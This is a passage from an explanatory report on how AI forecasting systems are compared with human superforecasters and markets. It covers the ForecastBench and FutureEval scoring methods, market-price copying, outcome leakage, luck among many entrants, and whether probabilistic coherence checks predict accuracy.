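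ForecastBench then converts the average result to its Brier Index by adding a constant, taking the square root, subtracting that from 1 and multiplying by 100. The constant is the market's average squared error over the pool of resolved questions. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. In August 2026 the constant was 0.0769, which gave them an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6, down from 80.3 in April. They had not changed any forecasts, but the pool of questions had become harder, which raised the constant. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable.

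Another method estimates question difficulty from the forecasters' results. ForecastBench uses it for market questions on a separate leaderboard for plain models. The method treats each squared error as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. Suppose forecaster A has squared errors of 0.04 and 0.16 on the first and second questions, and forecaster B has 0.20 and 0.36 on the second and third. Their Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.28, a gap of 0.18. But B is worse by only 0.04 on the one question they share, so the method attributes the remaining 0.14 to B's questions being harder.

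In the institute's simulations, which Dominus cites, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true order of skill, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

The Forecasting Research Institute based its July 2026 finding of likely parity on several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce at least as large a gap in the same direction about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first time an AI system had done so. Another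 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

FutureEval compares a team of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Metaculus chooses the professionals for their records on its platform and for how clearly they explain their reasoning. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see what the professionals had said.

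For each yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the median forecast of each team and computes

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability),

using the probabilities that the teams gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave 0.80 to what happened and the professionals gave 0.90, the bots score −11.8. A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
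|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6, calculated from p = 0.935 |

The bots showed no clear improvement during the first four seasons. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03 against the professionals, which means it gave roughly 18% less probability to what happened than they did. Metaculus calculated a p-value of 0.00001 for this loss. By summer 2026 the shortfall was about 0.3% (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

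The professionals still did better as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. But the professionals could read one another's forecasts, so each benefited from the group's work. The near-tie applies only to the strongest bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that its bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. The leading bot, laertes, had 661 points, and the leading person had 621. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the Cup before. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches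 and considers them less stringent than head-to-head tests.

### The human baseline from 2024

ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts are two years old. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. It also points to a large randomised trial in which teams outperformed individuals.

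The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that its comparison relies on an extrapolation "that grows less reliable over time", and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment replies that a round with the same design would fix this only temporarily.

The difficulty adjustment partly solves the problem. The superforecasters and Cassi's system share no market questions, but each has a score relative to the market prices of its own time. Comparing these scores is fair if markets were as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. The comparison understates the AI system's skill if markets have become more accurate since then, and overstates it if they have become less accurate. The mix of questions seems to matter less. Forecasters generally find it easier to beat the market on questions where the market is uncertain, but Dominus estimates that correcting for this would change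 the superforecasters' adjusted score by only 0.0006.

FutureEval avoids the frozen baseline by collecting new forecasts every season from people who can talk to one another. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited the large leads of Metaculus's professionals as evidence that AI had not caught up. Most of that lead has since disappeared in the spring and summer results. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so even a fresh baseline may not measure how well people forecast unaided.

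### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system can score fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

Dominus calculates how well a pure copier would do. The table gives Brier Index scores on market questions as of August 2026, with medians for the plain models that ForecastBench runs itself.

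| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Plain models that do not see the price | 51.5 |
| Plain models that see the price | 68.1 |
| A copier that repeats the price it sees | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the plain models score only slightly above 50, the score for always forecasting 0.5. Seeing the price adds about 16 points, but they would score higher still if they just repeated it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 score no higher than a forecaster that repeats the price. A score earned with prices in view is therefore weak evidence of how well a system forecasts subjects that no market covers.

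Copying market prices cannot fully explain the top results, because Cassi's system scores well above the copier. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. A forecaster with the same information as the traders could reach the same number independently, so a close match with the price does not prove copying.

Alur and colleagues ran a more direct test by blocking their system, the AIA Forecaster, from the main prediction-market sites. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, it had a Brier score of 0.085 without the market price, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. Showing it the price improved its score to 0.075. The questions had already resolved when the system answered them, so outcomes could have leaked. If none did, and the blocking worked, the system found by itself most of the information reflected in the market price, and some that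 was not.

A different test suggests that some systems still depend on the market. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times experiment that compared an AI system with market prices on US Federal Reserve decisions. The system only matched the market, and its explanations cited market trackers as a starting point. Before the interest rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at times below 90%. This is only one decision, but it shows how following the market closely leads a forecaster to repeat the market's errors.

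### No detectable difference

Two forecasters can differ in accuracy even when the p-value is high, because the test may have included too few questions to detect the difference. Metaculus warns readers not to mistake the spring result for a tie, and the interval around that result includes both a human lead of almost five points and a bot lead of more than two. On ForecastBench's market questions, Cassi's adjusted score is better than the superforecasters' by 0.0047, but the 95% interval around each score is about 0.034 wide, or seven times that difference.

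The interval for the spring result excludes a human lead anywhere near the 20 points of the second quarter of 2025. This is reasonable evidence that the best bots are good enough on questions of this kind for someone who would accept forecasts up to five points worse than the professionals', perhaps because the bots' forecasts take minutes and cost a few dollars. The evidence does not yet show which team is better.

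The average gap in the summer season was closer to zero, at 0.26 points, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are nearly equal. Its two-sided p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring, so the summer data are compatible with a lead of about six points for either team. Wilson also finds that the improvement between the two seasons was not statistically significant (p = 0.784).

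### Luck among many entrants

The winner of a large contest usually looks better than it is. Suppose 100 equally skilled bots enter a tournament, and luck moves each bot's score independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the winner will score about 7.5 points above its true skill.

Stories of trading profits have the same weakness. Astral Codex Ten mentions a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. To judge how much skill that took, we would need to know how many other people tried something similar and lost their money.

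Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market. The standard is high because the test uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days more recent than the price forecasters saw. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both did significantly better. If none of the 90 entries with unclear results had a real advantage, about two would still appear to beat the market by chance.

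Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for these two forecasters because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the beginning. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it had already reached the top of the same leaderboard, partly through the same questions.

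Testing the winners on new questions is a better remedy, and FutureEval does this. Metaculus chooses the bot team using only questions that the professionals do not answer, then compares that team with the professionals on the rest, so good luck on the first set does not help a bot on the second. The bot that did best on the first set in spring scored −4.51 against the professionals when Metaculus tested it alone.

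Several bots have also done well repeatedly. Of the 173 bots in the spring FutureEval season, manticAI came fourth and cassi sixth. In the August standings of the summer Metaculus Cup, against mostly different competitors, cassi was fourth and manticAI fifth. The same bots would seldom place near the top of both contests by luck alone.

### Leakage in tests on past questions

Developers often test AI forecasters on questions that have already resolved, to avoid waiting for events to unfold. It is difficult to keep the outcomes from the forecaster, since a language model's training data may include them. For example, a model trained on data through late 2024 could answer a question about who will win the US presidential election of November 2024 by recalling the result instead of forecasting it.

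Search tools can also leak answers. Alur and colleagues give the example of asking a forecaster, as if it were July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. A search for analysis of the share price may return a page that gives the answer, even if the developer has set the search tool to exclude anything published after July. Websites update old pages, and search tools often get publication dates wrong. The team notes that such a cutoff is hard to enforce, citing a 2025 paper by Paleka and colleagues on pitfalls in evaluating language model forecasters.

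Even the choice of questions can leak information about their outcomes. Suppose that in 2025 a tester collects resolved questions, including some that ask whether an event will happen by 2050. Those questions can have resolved already only if the event has happened or become impossible. If most of them resolved because the event happened, a forecaster could score well by giving high probabilities to every question with a distant deadline. The date on which a market actually closed can also reveal the outcome, so Alur and colleagues showed their system only the originally announced closing date.

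They also used a language model to look for leaks in the search results, and checked its output by hand on 502 samples. It caught 16 of the 25 real leaks and raised 65 false alarms. Removing every flagged result raised the system's Brier score on ForecastBench only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In a stricter check, they replaced the forecast with 0.5 on every question that had at least five flagged results, and the score rose to 0.1166. Since the detector missed about a third of the leaks in the sample, these checks can't rule out every effect of leakage, but they make a large one unlikely.

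This matters for the claim that the AIA Forecaster matched superforecasters in 2025, because that comparison used past questions. On the original 498 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110 (lower is better). The system's score includes a final adjustment that moves its forecasts away from 0.5. When Alur and colleagues applied the same kind of adjustment to the superforecasters' forecasts, at the strength that most improved their score, the system still scored slightly better.

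A forecaster cannot look up the outcome of a live question. On the 64 live markets, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111. This supports the earlier results, but 64 markets are too few to show which was more accurate.

### Accuracy and added information

Averaging the market price with a less accurate AI forecast can produce a forecast more accurate than either. Alur and colleagues assembled a harder test from 322 actively traded markets that resolved in April and May 2025, with forecasts at five dates for each. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI forecast, scored 0.106.

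A little algebra shows how this is possible. If the AI forecast has weight w and the market price has weight 1 − w, then

Brier score of the average = w × (AI's score) + (1 − w) × (market's score) − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the mean squared difference between the AI forecasts and the market prices. The last term reduces the error whenever the two disagree. A system that copies the market has a D of zero and adds nothing. Adding random noise to the market price does not help either, because on average the noise worsens the AI's own score by exactly as much as it raises D.

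A small weight on the AI forecast therefore helps only if D is larger than the gap between the two scores, which is 0.015 here. The reported scores imply that D was about 0.04, which corresponds to a typical disagreement of about 0.2 between the two probabilities. The AI forecaster tended to depart from the market in the right direction but went too far. A user would have done better than the market by moving its price a third of the way towards the AI forecast, but worse by replacing the price entirely.

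The weight of one third has a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. The five forecasts for each market share an outcome, so the 1,610 forecasts provide much less evidence than forecasts of 1,610 separate events would. The test also used past questions, so any leaked outcomes would look like added information.

On the 76 market questions from ForecastBench, however, averaging the AIA Forecaster's forecasts with the market price made them slightly worse, raising the score from 0.075 to 0.079. The forecaster had already seen the price when it made those forecasts.

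### Horizons and topics

These records mostly cover events between a few days and a few months away. The spring FutureEval questions opened from January to April 2026 and resolved by the end of May. ForecastBench adds a system to its main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so a new entry's first ranking reflects at most about seven weeks of outcomes. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, meaning traders considered the outcome nearly settled.

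Metaculus asked about a much wider range of topics, including politics, economics, elections, technology, health, climate, law, space, sport and nuclear risks. One question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and another whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Bots and professionals also had to forecast numbers and answer multiple-choice questions, but the two teams shared only nine multiple-choice questions, too few to compare them on that format.

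Good Judgment complains that many ForecastBench questions are unlike those its clients ask. For example, ForecastBench counts whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo as a market question, although it can largely be answered from sports statistics. Alur and colleagues had a similar concern and left sport and weather out of their harder test, keeping politics, policy, economics, finance and technology. Their system beat the market on ForecastBench's questions but did worse than the market on the harder test. The change of topic may have made forecasting harder for the system, but the markets in the harder test were also actively traded, which tends to make prices more accurate.

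Some questions remain difficult for AI forecasters even at short range. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports weaker results on conditional questions and on questions about AI progress.

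## Comparing models on coherence and accuracy

If more coherent models are also more accurate, people could use consistency checks to compare AI forecasters without waiting for outcomes. Several teams have scored the same models on both properties. Coherence and accuracy are usually correlated, but how strongly depends on the check, the questions and how testers ask them.

### Consistency checks for answers nobody can grade

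*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed consistency checks for AI systems whose answers people cannot grade, either because the system is better than any human judge or because the outcome has not happened yet.

Fluri and colleagues first tried the idea on chess, which programs play far better than people. The program Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). When a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring it doesn't change who is winning. They applied seven such changes to each of 200,000 positions, and in 0.6% of cases the program's rating moved by more than 0.25. Letting the program search eight times as many continuations reduced the failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A stronger version was more consistent, but even superhuman play did not eliminate the contradictions.

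The team then tested two of OpenAI's language models on 380 forecasting questions, most about events in 2025 or later. The table shows the share of checks with a strong violation, meaning one larger than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
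| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third check covers quantities such as the men's 100-metre world record, which can only fall over time. GPT-4, the more capable model, did better on all four checks, though only slightly on Bayes' rule. Random variation between runs explained little of the inconsistency. When the team repeated identical questions instead of rewording them, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations.

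Making GPT-4 more consistent on one check did not make it more consistent on the others. When Fluri and colleagues told it to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Its violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule did not change significantly. They also warned that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". Since most of the forecasting questions had not resolved, they could not tell whether the more consistent model was also more accurate.

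### From base questions to a violation score

Paleka and colleagues built their checks from questions with known outcomes. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write 1,000 more from news articles. Questions based on news reports would mostly resolve as yes, so the model changed some names and details to produce events that might not have happened. All the questions resolved in the summer of 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

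OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned these base questions into sets of related ones. For the negation check, it wrote the opposite of a single question. Other checks combine two or three questions. To avoid absurd combinations, such as SpaceX's valuation given a rise in Sri Lankan rice production, the team had a model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check. Another model call discarded sets whose questions did not have the intended relation. In one finished set, the questions are whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy before 2028, and whether both will happen.

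Each forecaster answered every question in a separate query. Most answered 5,000 sets, 500 for each of the ten checks. OpenAI's o1-preview was expensive to run, so it answered only 50 per check.

The violation score is an arbitrage profit. If a bettor could trade without limit at fixed prices, any contradiction would yield an infinite profit, so the team assumed a market maker whose prices move with trading. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ receives ln p₁ − ln p₀ if the event happens and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss.

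Take the forecaster that gives each of two parties a 0.6 chance of winning. The trader moves both prices to 0.5. On the winning party, the trader receives ln 0.5 − ln 0.6 = −0.18, and on the losing party ln 0.5 − ln 0.4 = 0.22. The total is about 0.04 whichever party wins. For any event with probability p whose negation has probability q, the largest guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

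| Event | Negation | Sum | Guaranteed profit V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Doubling the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the profit. The last pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1, as does the sum of 0.50 and 0.60, but the profit is more than five times as large. The forecaster gives the negation a probability of 0.01, while its probability for the event implies 0.11, a serious difference for anyone who has to plan for a rare event. A forecaster fails a check when V is at least 0.01.

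Because the payments are differences in logarithmic scores, V is also the amount by which some coherent set of forecasts would improve the total logarithmic score, however the events turned out. The same definition works for all ten rules, so the team could add up violations of different kinds. For the conditional check, the formula compares the stated probability that A and B both happen with the product of the stated probabilities of A and of B given A. If a forecaster gives 0.5 to A, 0.4 to B given A, and 0.3 to both happening, the last answer should have been 0.2, and V is about 0.013.

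Paleka and colleagues also used a "frequentist" score. A forecaster that simulated the future many times and reported how often each event occurred would break the rules slightly by chance. The score expresses a violation as a multiple of that chance variation.

### Which checks track accuracy

The table lists the ten checks, how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed them on the platform questions, and how strongly violations correlated with Brier scores across forecasters. A positive correlation means forecasters whose predictions allowed larger arbitrage profits tended to have worse Brier scores.

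| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | o1-mini failures | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Nesting: A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
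| And | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is no less than P(A) or P(B), and no more than P(A) + P(B) | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
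| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.62 makes coherence a useful but imprecise guide to accuracy. If both scores follow a bell curve across forecasters, the more coherent of two randomly chosen forecasters is also the more accurate about 71% of the time, compared with 87% at a correlation of 0.92. The overall correlations were higher with the frequentist measure, at 0.85 and 0.66.

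These figures come from only 14 forecasters on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions, according to the team's plots. For the ten checks together, the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.13 to 0.87, and the interval around 0.49 runs from about −0.12 to 0.83. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 14 forecasters used only nine underlying models, several of which were tested both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. All the models date from 2024, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and current ones are much stronger.

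The team left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. This made their test harder to pass, because very weak models tend to be both incoherent and inaccurate, and a few of them can produce a high correlation on their own.

The conditional check's correlation is the highest of ten, and the highest of many noisy numbers is usually an overestimate. It is reassuring that the conditional and chained conditional checks had the two highest correlations on both sets of questions. The negation check's correlation, however, changed from 0.60 on one set to −0.36 on the other.

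Hedging may explain part of the pattern. A constant forecast of 0.5 fails only the two conditional checks and the "but" check, and these three had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. A model that keeps its answers near 0.5 may look coherent on the other seven checks but get a worse Brier score, which would weaken or even reverse the correlation between those checks and accuracy. People who use coherence as a sign of accuracy should therefore prefer checks that a forecaster cannot pass by hedging.

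Newer systems still give inconsistent probabilities. When exactly one of three or more outcomes must happen, their probabilities should sum to 1. The sums from Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecaster were typically off by about 0.47, more than twice the typical gap for a question and its negation.

### Betting against forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions designed so that the logical relations between them are certain. Each model receives a stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, with the dates but without the company's name. The next day's return must fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or at least 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "between −1 and 1" or "not below −1". The model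 forecasts the probability of each event in a separate session.

A computer then searches for the set of bets against all 14 answers that has the largest worst-case profit, with total stakes capped at one dollar. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The search covers every contradiction among the 14 answers, including those that involve many events, whereas Paleka and colleagues tested one chosen rule at a time.

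In one example, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two parts sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the whole. The bettor buys a third of a contract on each part and sells a third of a contract on the whole, receiving 0.0334/3 = 0.0111 dollars at the start. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one part and owes the same amount on the whole. Otherwise no contract pays out, so the bettor keeps the 0.0111 dollars in every case.

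Coherence varied far more than accuracy. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of almost 100. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence (the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero), but only 32 did in accuracy. The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

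The narrow range of Brier scores is unsurprising, because daily stock returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve with a mean of zero, a forecaster that took its probabilities from that curve would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 events, and every model scored within about 0.011 of that. The accuracy ranking therefore mostly measures how closely each model matched the ordinary frequencies of large and small returns. It is a poor guide to skill at forecasting elections or wars, where a forecaster has to find and weigh evidence.

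Some of the agreement between the rankings also follows from arithmetic. Because true probabilities are coherent, a model whose answers are 0.2 away from the nearest coherent set must miss the true probability by at least 0.2 on at least one of the 14 forecasts. That adds at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003, to its expected Brier score. The least coherent model's contradictions therefore account for at least 0.003 of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst Brier scores, and probably more.

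Leakage could also strengthen the correlation. The stock returns date from August to December 2025, and several models' training data extend beyond that period. The models received real dates, so some may have reproduced market movements from memorised data. Andrews and Sarkar warn that this could affect the accuracy scores, and note that a model that had memorised the outcomes would also be perfectly coherent. Such a model would rank high on both lists without any forecasting skill. The warning does not apply to GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released before the period began.

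### Wording and irrelevant context

A model's coherence also depends on the prompt. In one experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar kept the same 14 events but added a short personal note to each question. Most of the notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, even remarks that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Coherence fell most when the user said that they felt optimistic or that their gut feeling was a probability of "around 70%". Such irrelevant details could make the guaranteed profit about ten times as large.

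An anchoring note could make a model's forecasts incoherent by pulling its probabilities for an event and its negation towards the same number. Suppose the model would otherwise give 0.30 to the event and 0.70 to its negation, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The event's probability rises to 0.34 and its negation's stays at 0.70, so the two now sum to 1.04.

Relevant information can also reduce coherence. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but telling it to count the returns itself made its answers much less coherent, perhaps because it counted differently in different sessions. Naming the company made the answers slightly less coherent, and adding a recent headline about it made them much less coherent. Real forecasting systems read many news articles before they answer, so a test with bare prompts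 may overstate how coherent they are in use.

Forecasts were less coherent when questions linked several events. When the researchers asked about two stocks and added 16 questions about their joint movements, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, more than the total profit in the basic test. A longer list of events gives the bettor more opportunities to profit, so the researchers also compared lists of equal length and found that those with closer logical links still produced more incoherence.

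By contrast, asking about all 14 events in a single query nearly eliminated incoherence, and what remained was about what rounding would cause. Averaging up to five runs helped only modestly, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in every run. The model could evidently produce coherent probabilities when given the events together, but it did not reconstruct the related events when given only one.

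A coherence score, like a track record, therefore describes a model together with its setup, including its prompt. Andrews and Sarkar have not shown that their ranking of the 15 models would stay the same with other prompts.

### Checks that nearly every model passes

The Prophet Arena benchmark shows the effect of a consistency check that is too easy. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) used it to test language models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi. An event may contain several yes-or-no markets. For example, an event about the price of Bitcoin at the end of 2026 may have one market for a price above $200,000 and another for a price above $220,000.

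The nesting rule means that the higher price level cannot be more likely than the lower one. The benchmark's "logical chain score" is the share of neighbouring pairs that a model ranks correctly when such markets are arranged in order. If a model gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.30 to four rising price levels, it ranks two of the three pairs correctly and scores 0.67. Another score is the share of events for which the model's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes sum to about 1.

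Nearly every model did well. Scores ranged from 0.901 to 0.999 for chains and from 0.993 to 0.996 for mutually exclusive outcomes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models have mature logical reasoning skills, but their setup made the task easy. Each model saw the whole event and gave probabilities for all its markets together, much like the single query that almost eliminated incoherence in the stock-return test. It also saw the current market prices, which traders have a financial reason to keep roughly consistent. The chain score doesn't account for the size of a violation or penalize ties, so a model that always answered 0.5 would get a perfect score.

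DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score on mutually exclusive outcomes, 0.996, but the worst Brier score, 0.303, which is worse than always answering 0.5. Grok-3-Mini had the lowest chain score, 0.901, but its Brier score of 0.189 was close to the best model's 0.184. Across the 21 models with published consistency scores, the rank correlation between chain score and accuracy is only about 0.24, which could easily be due to chance.

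Confident answers can also make a model look coherent. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) studied factual questions, not forecasts. Some of their questions take two steps, and answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right. Once a model has the answer to the first step, it should therefore be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question.

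They measured the confidence of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters in several ways. When they asked it to state a probability, it broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions. When they sampled 16 answers and took the share that agreed as its confidence, it broke the rule on 31%. But the stated probabilities were almost all close to 1, and a model that is certain of everything rarely contradicts itself. Correct answers had a higher stated probability than wrong ones only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They had higher agreement 83% of the time. So the measure that looked more coherent was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the violations under the agreement measure may come from the measure itself, since how often a model gives an answer need not equal its confidence in that answer.

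Matta and colleagues also tested nine other models and found that size did not clearly predict most of their coherence measures. In earlier work cited by Paleka and colleagues, Raj and colleagues (2023) found a similar result on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. A model's accuracy had little or no correlation with its consistency on reworded questions.

### What a correlation across models can show

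Coherence and accuracy may be correlated because general ability improves both. A more capable model understands questions more precisely, makes fewer arithmetic mistakes and knows more about the world. If general ability had a correlation of 0.8 with each, and nothing else connected them, their correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, close to the 0.62 that Paleka and colleagues found for all ten checks on the platform questions.

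They recognised the problem and, for comparison, correlated each model's error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with its Brier scores. The correlations were 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for the consistency checks. With so few forecasters, differences of 0.07 and 0.11 mean little. An ordinary knowledge test was about as good a guide to which of these models forecast best, and only the conditional checks were a much better one. To find out what coherence adds, researchers would need to compare models of similar general ability, or many more models.

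General ability is probably not the whole explanation. In the stock-return test, GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer and much stronger general models. A habit of working from simple frequencies would help with both coherence and accuracy on that task, and a less capable model may have it. There is also some evidence that training for accuracy can improve coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a theoretical paper on evaluating models without known outcomes, cites a 2025 finding that reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced violations of the ten checks. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

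Even if a common cause explains the correlation between coherence and accuracy, coherence could help people choose between models, just as a barometer helps people predict rain without causing it. But the correlation has to hold for the models they are choosing between. It could disappear if developers train their models to pass the checks, as Paleka and colleagues warn, or if all the candidates are so coherent that the remaining differences are noise. The platform and news questions resolved within months, so the team's set of checks for events up to 2028 relies on the correlation continuing over longer periods.

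Even a reliable ranking of models would not validate a particular forecast. In the stock-return test, the most accurate of the 15 models still scored 0.197, hardly better than a bell curve, so a high rank did not mean a model's forecasts contained much information. A correlation across models is based on their average scores, so we cannot tell from it whether a given model is more accurate on questions where its answers are coherent than on those where they conflict.

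Someone who has to rely on one forecast can learn more by checking the coherence of that forecast directly. If a model gives 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, the answers sum to 1.2, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.1 or more. If it gives 0.7 and 0.3, the answers are coherent, but the check doesn't limit how wrong they could be.

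## Testing coherence where the true probability is known

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a forecast was right. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, 70% may still have been the correct probability given the evidence. When researchers construct the problem themselves, they can calculate the correct probability from the rules they used and measure how far off a particular answer is.

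Earlier tests of coherence used events whose true probability was unknown. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three other models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. All four models broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors, and the larger model in each family broke them less.

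Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models pull their answers towards 0.5, as people do according to one psychological theory. Suppose a forecaster starts from coherent probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.7 for A or B. If it multiplies each probability by 0.8 and adds 0.1, its answers are 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66. The first two sum to 0.76, 0.10 more than the third, which they should equal. Its answers for an event and its negation would still sum to 1, so checking that sum would miss the distortion.

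### A direct answer and its parts

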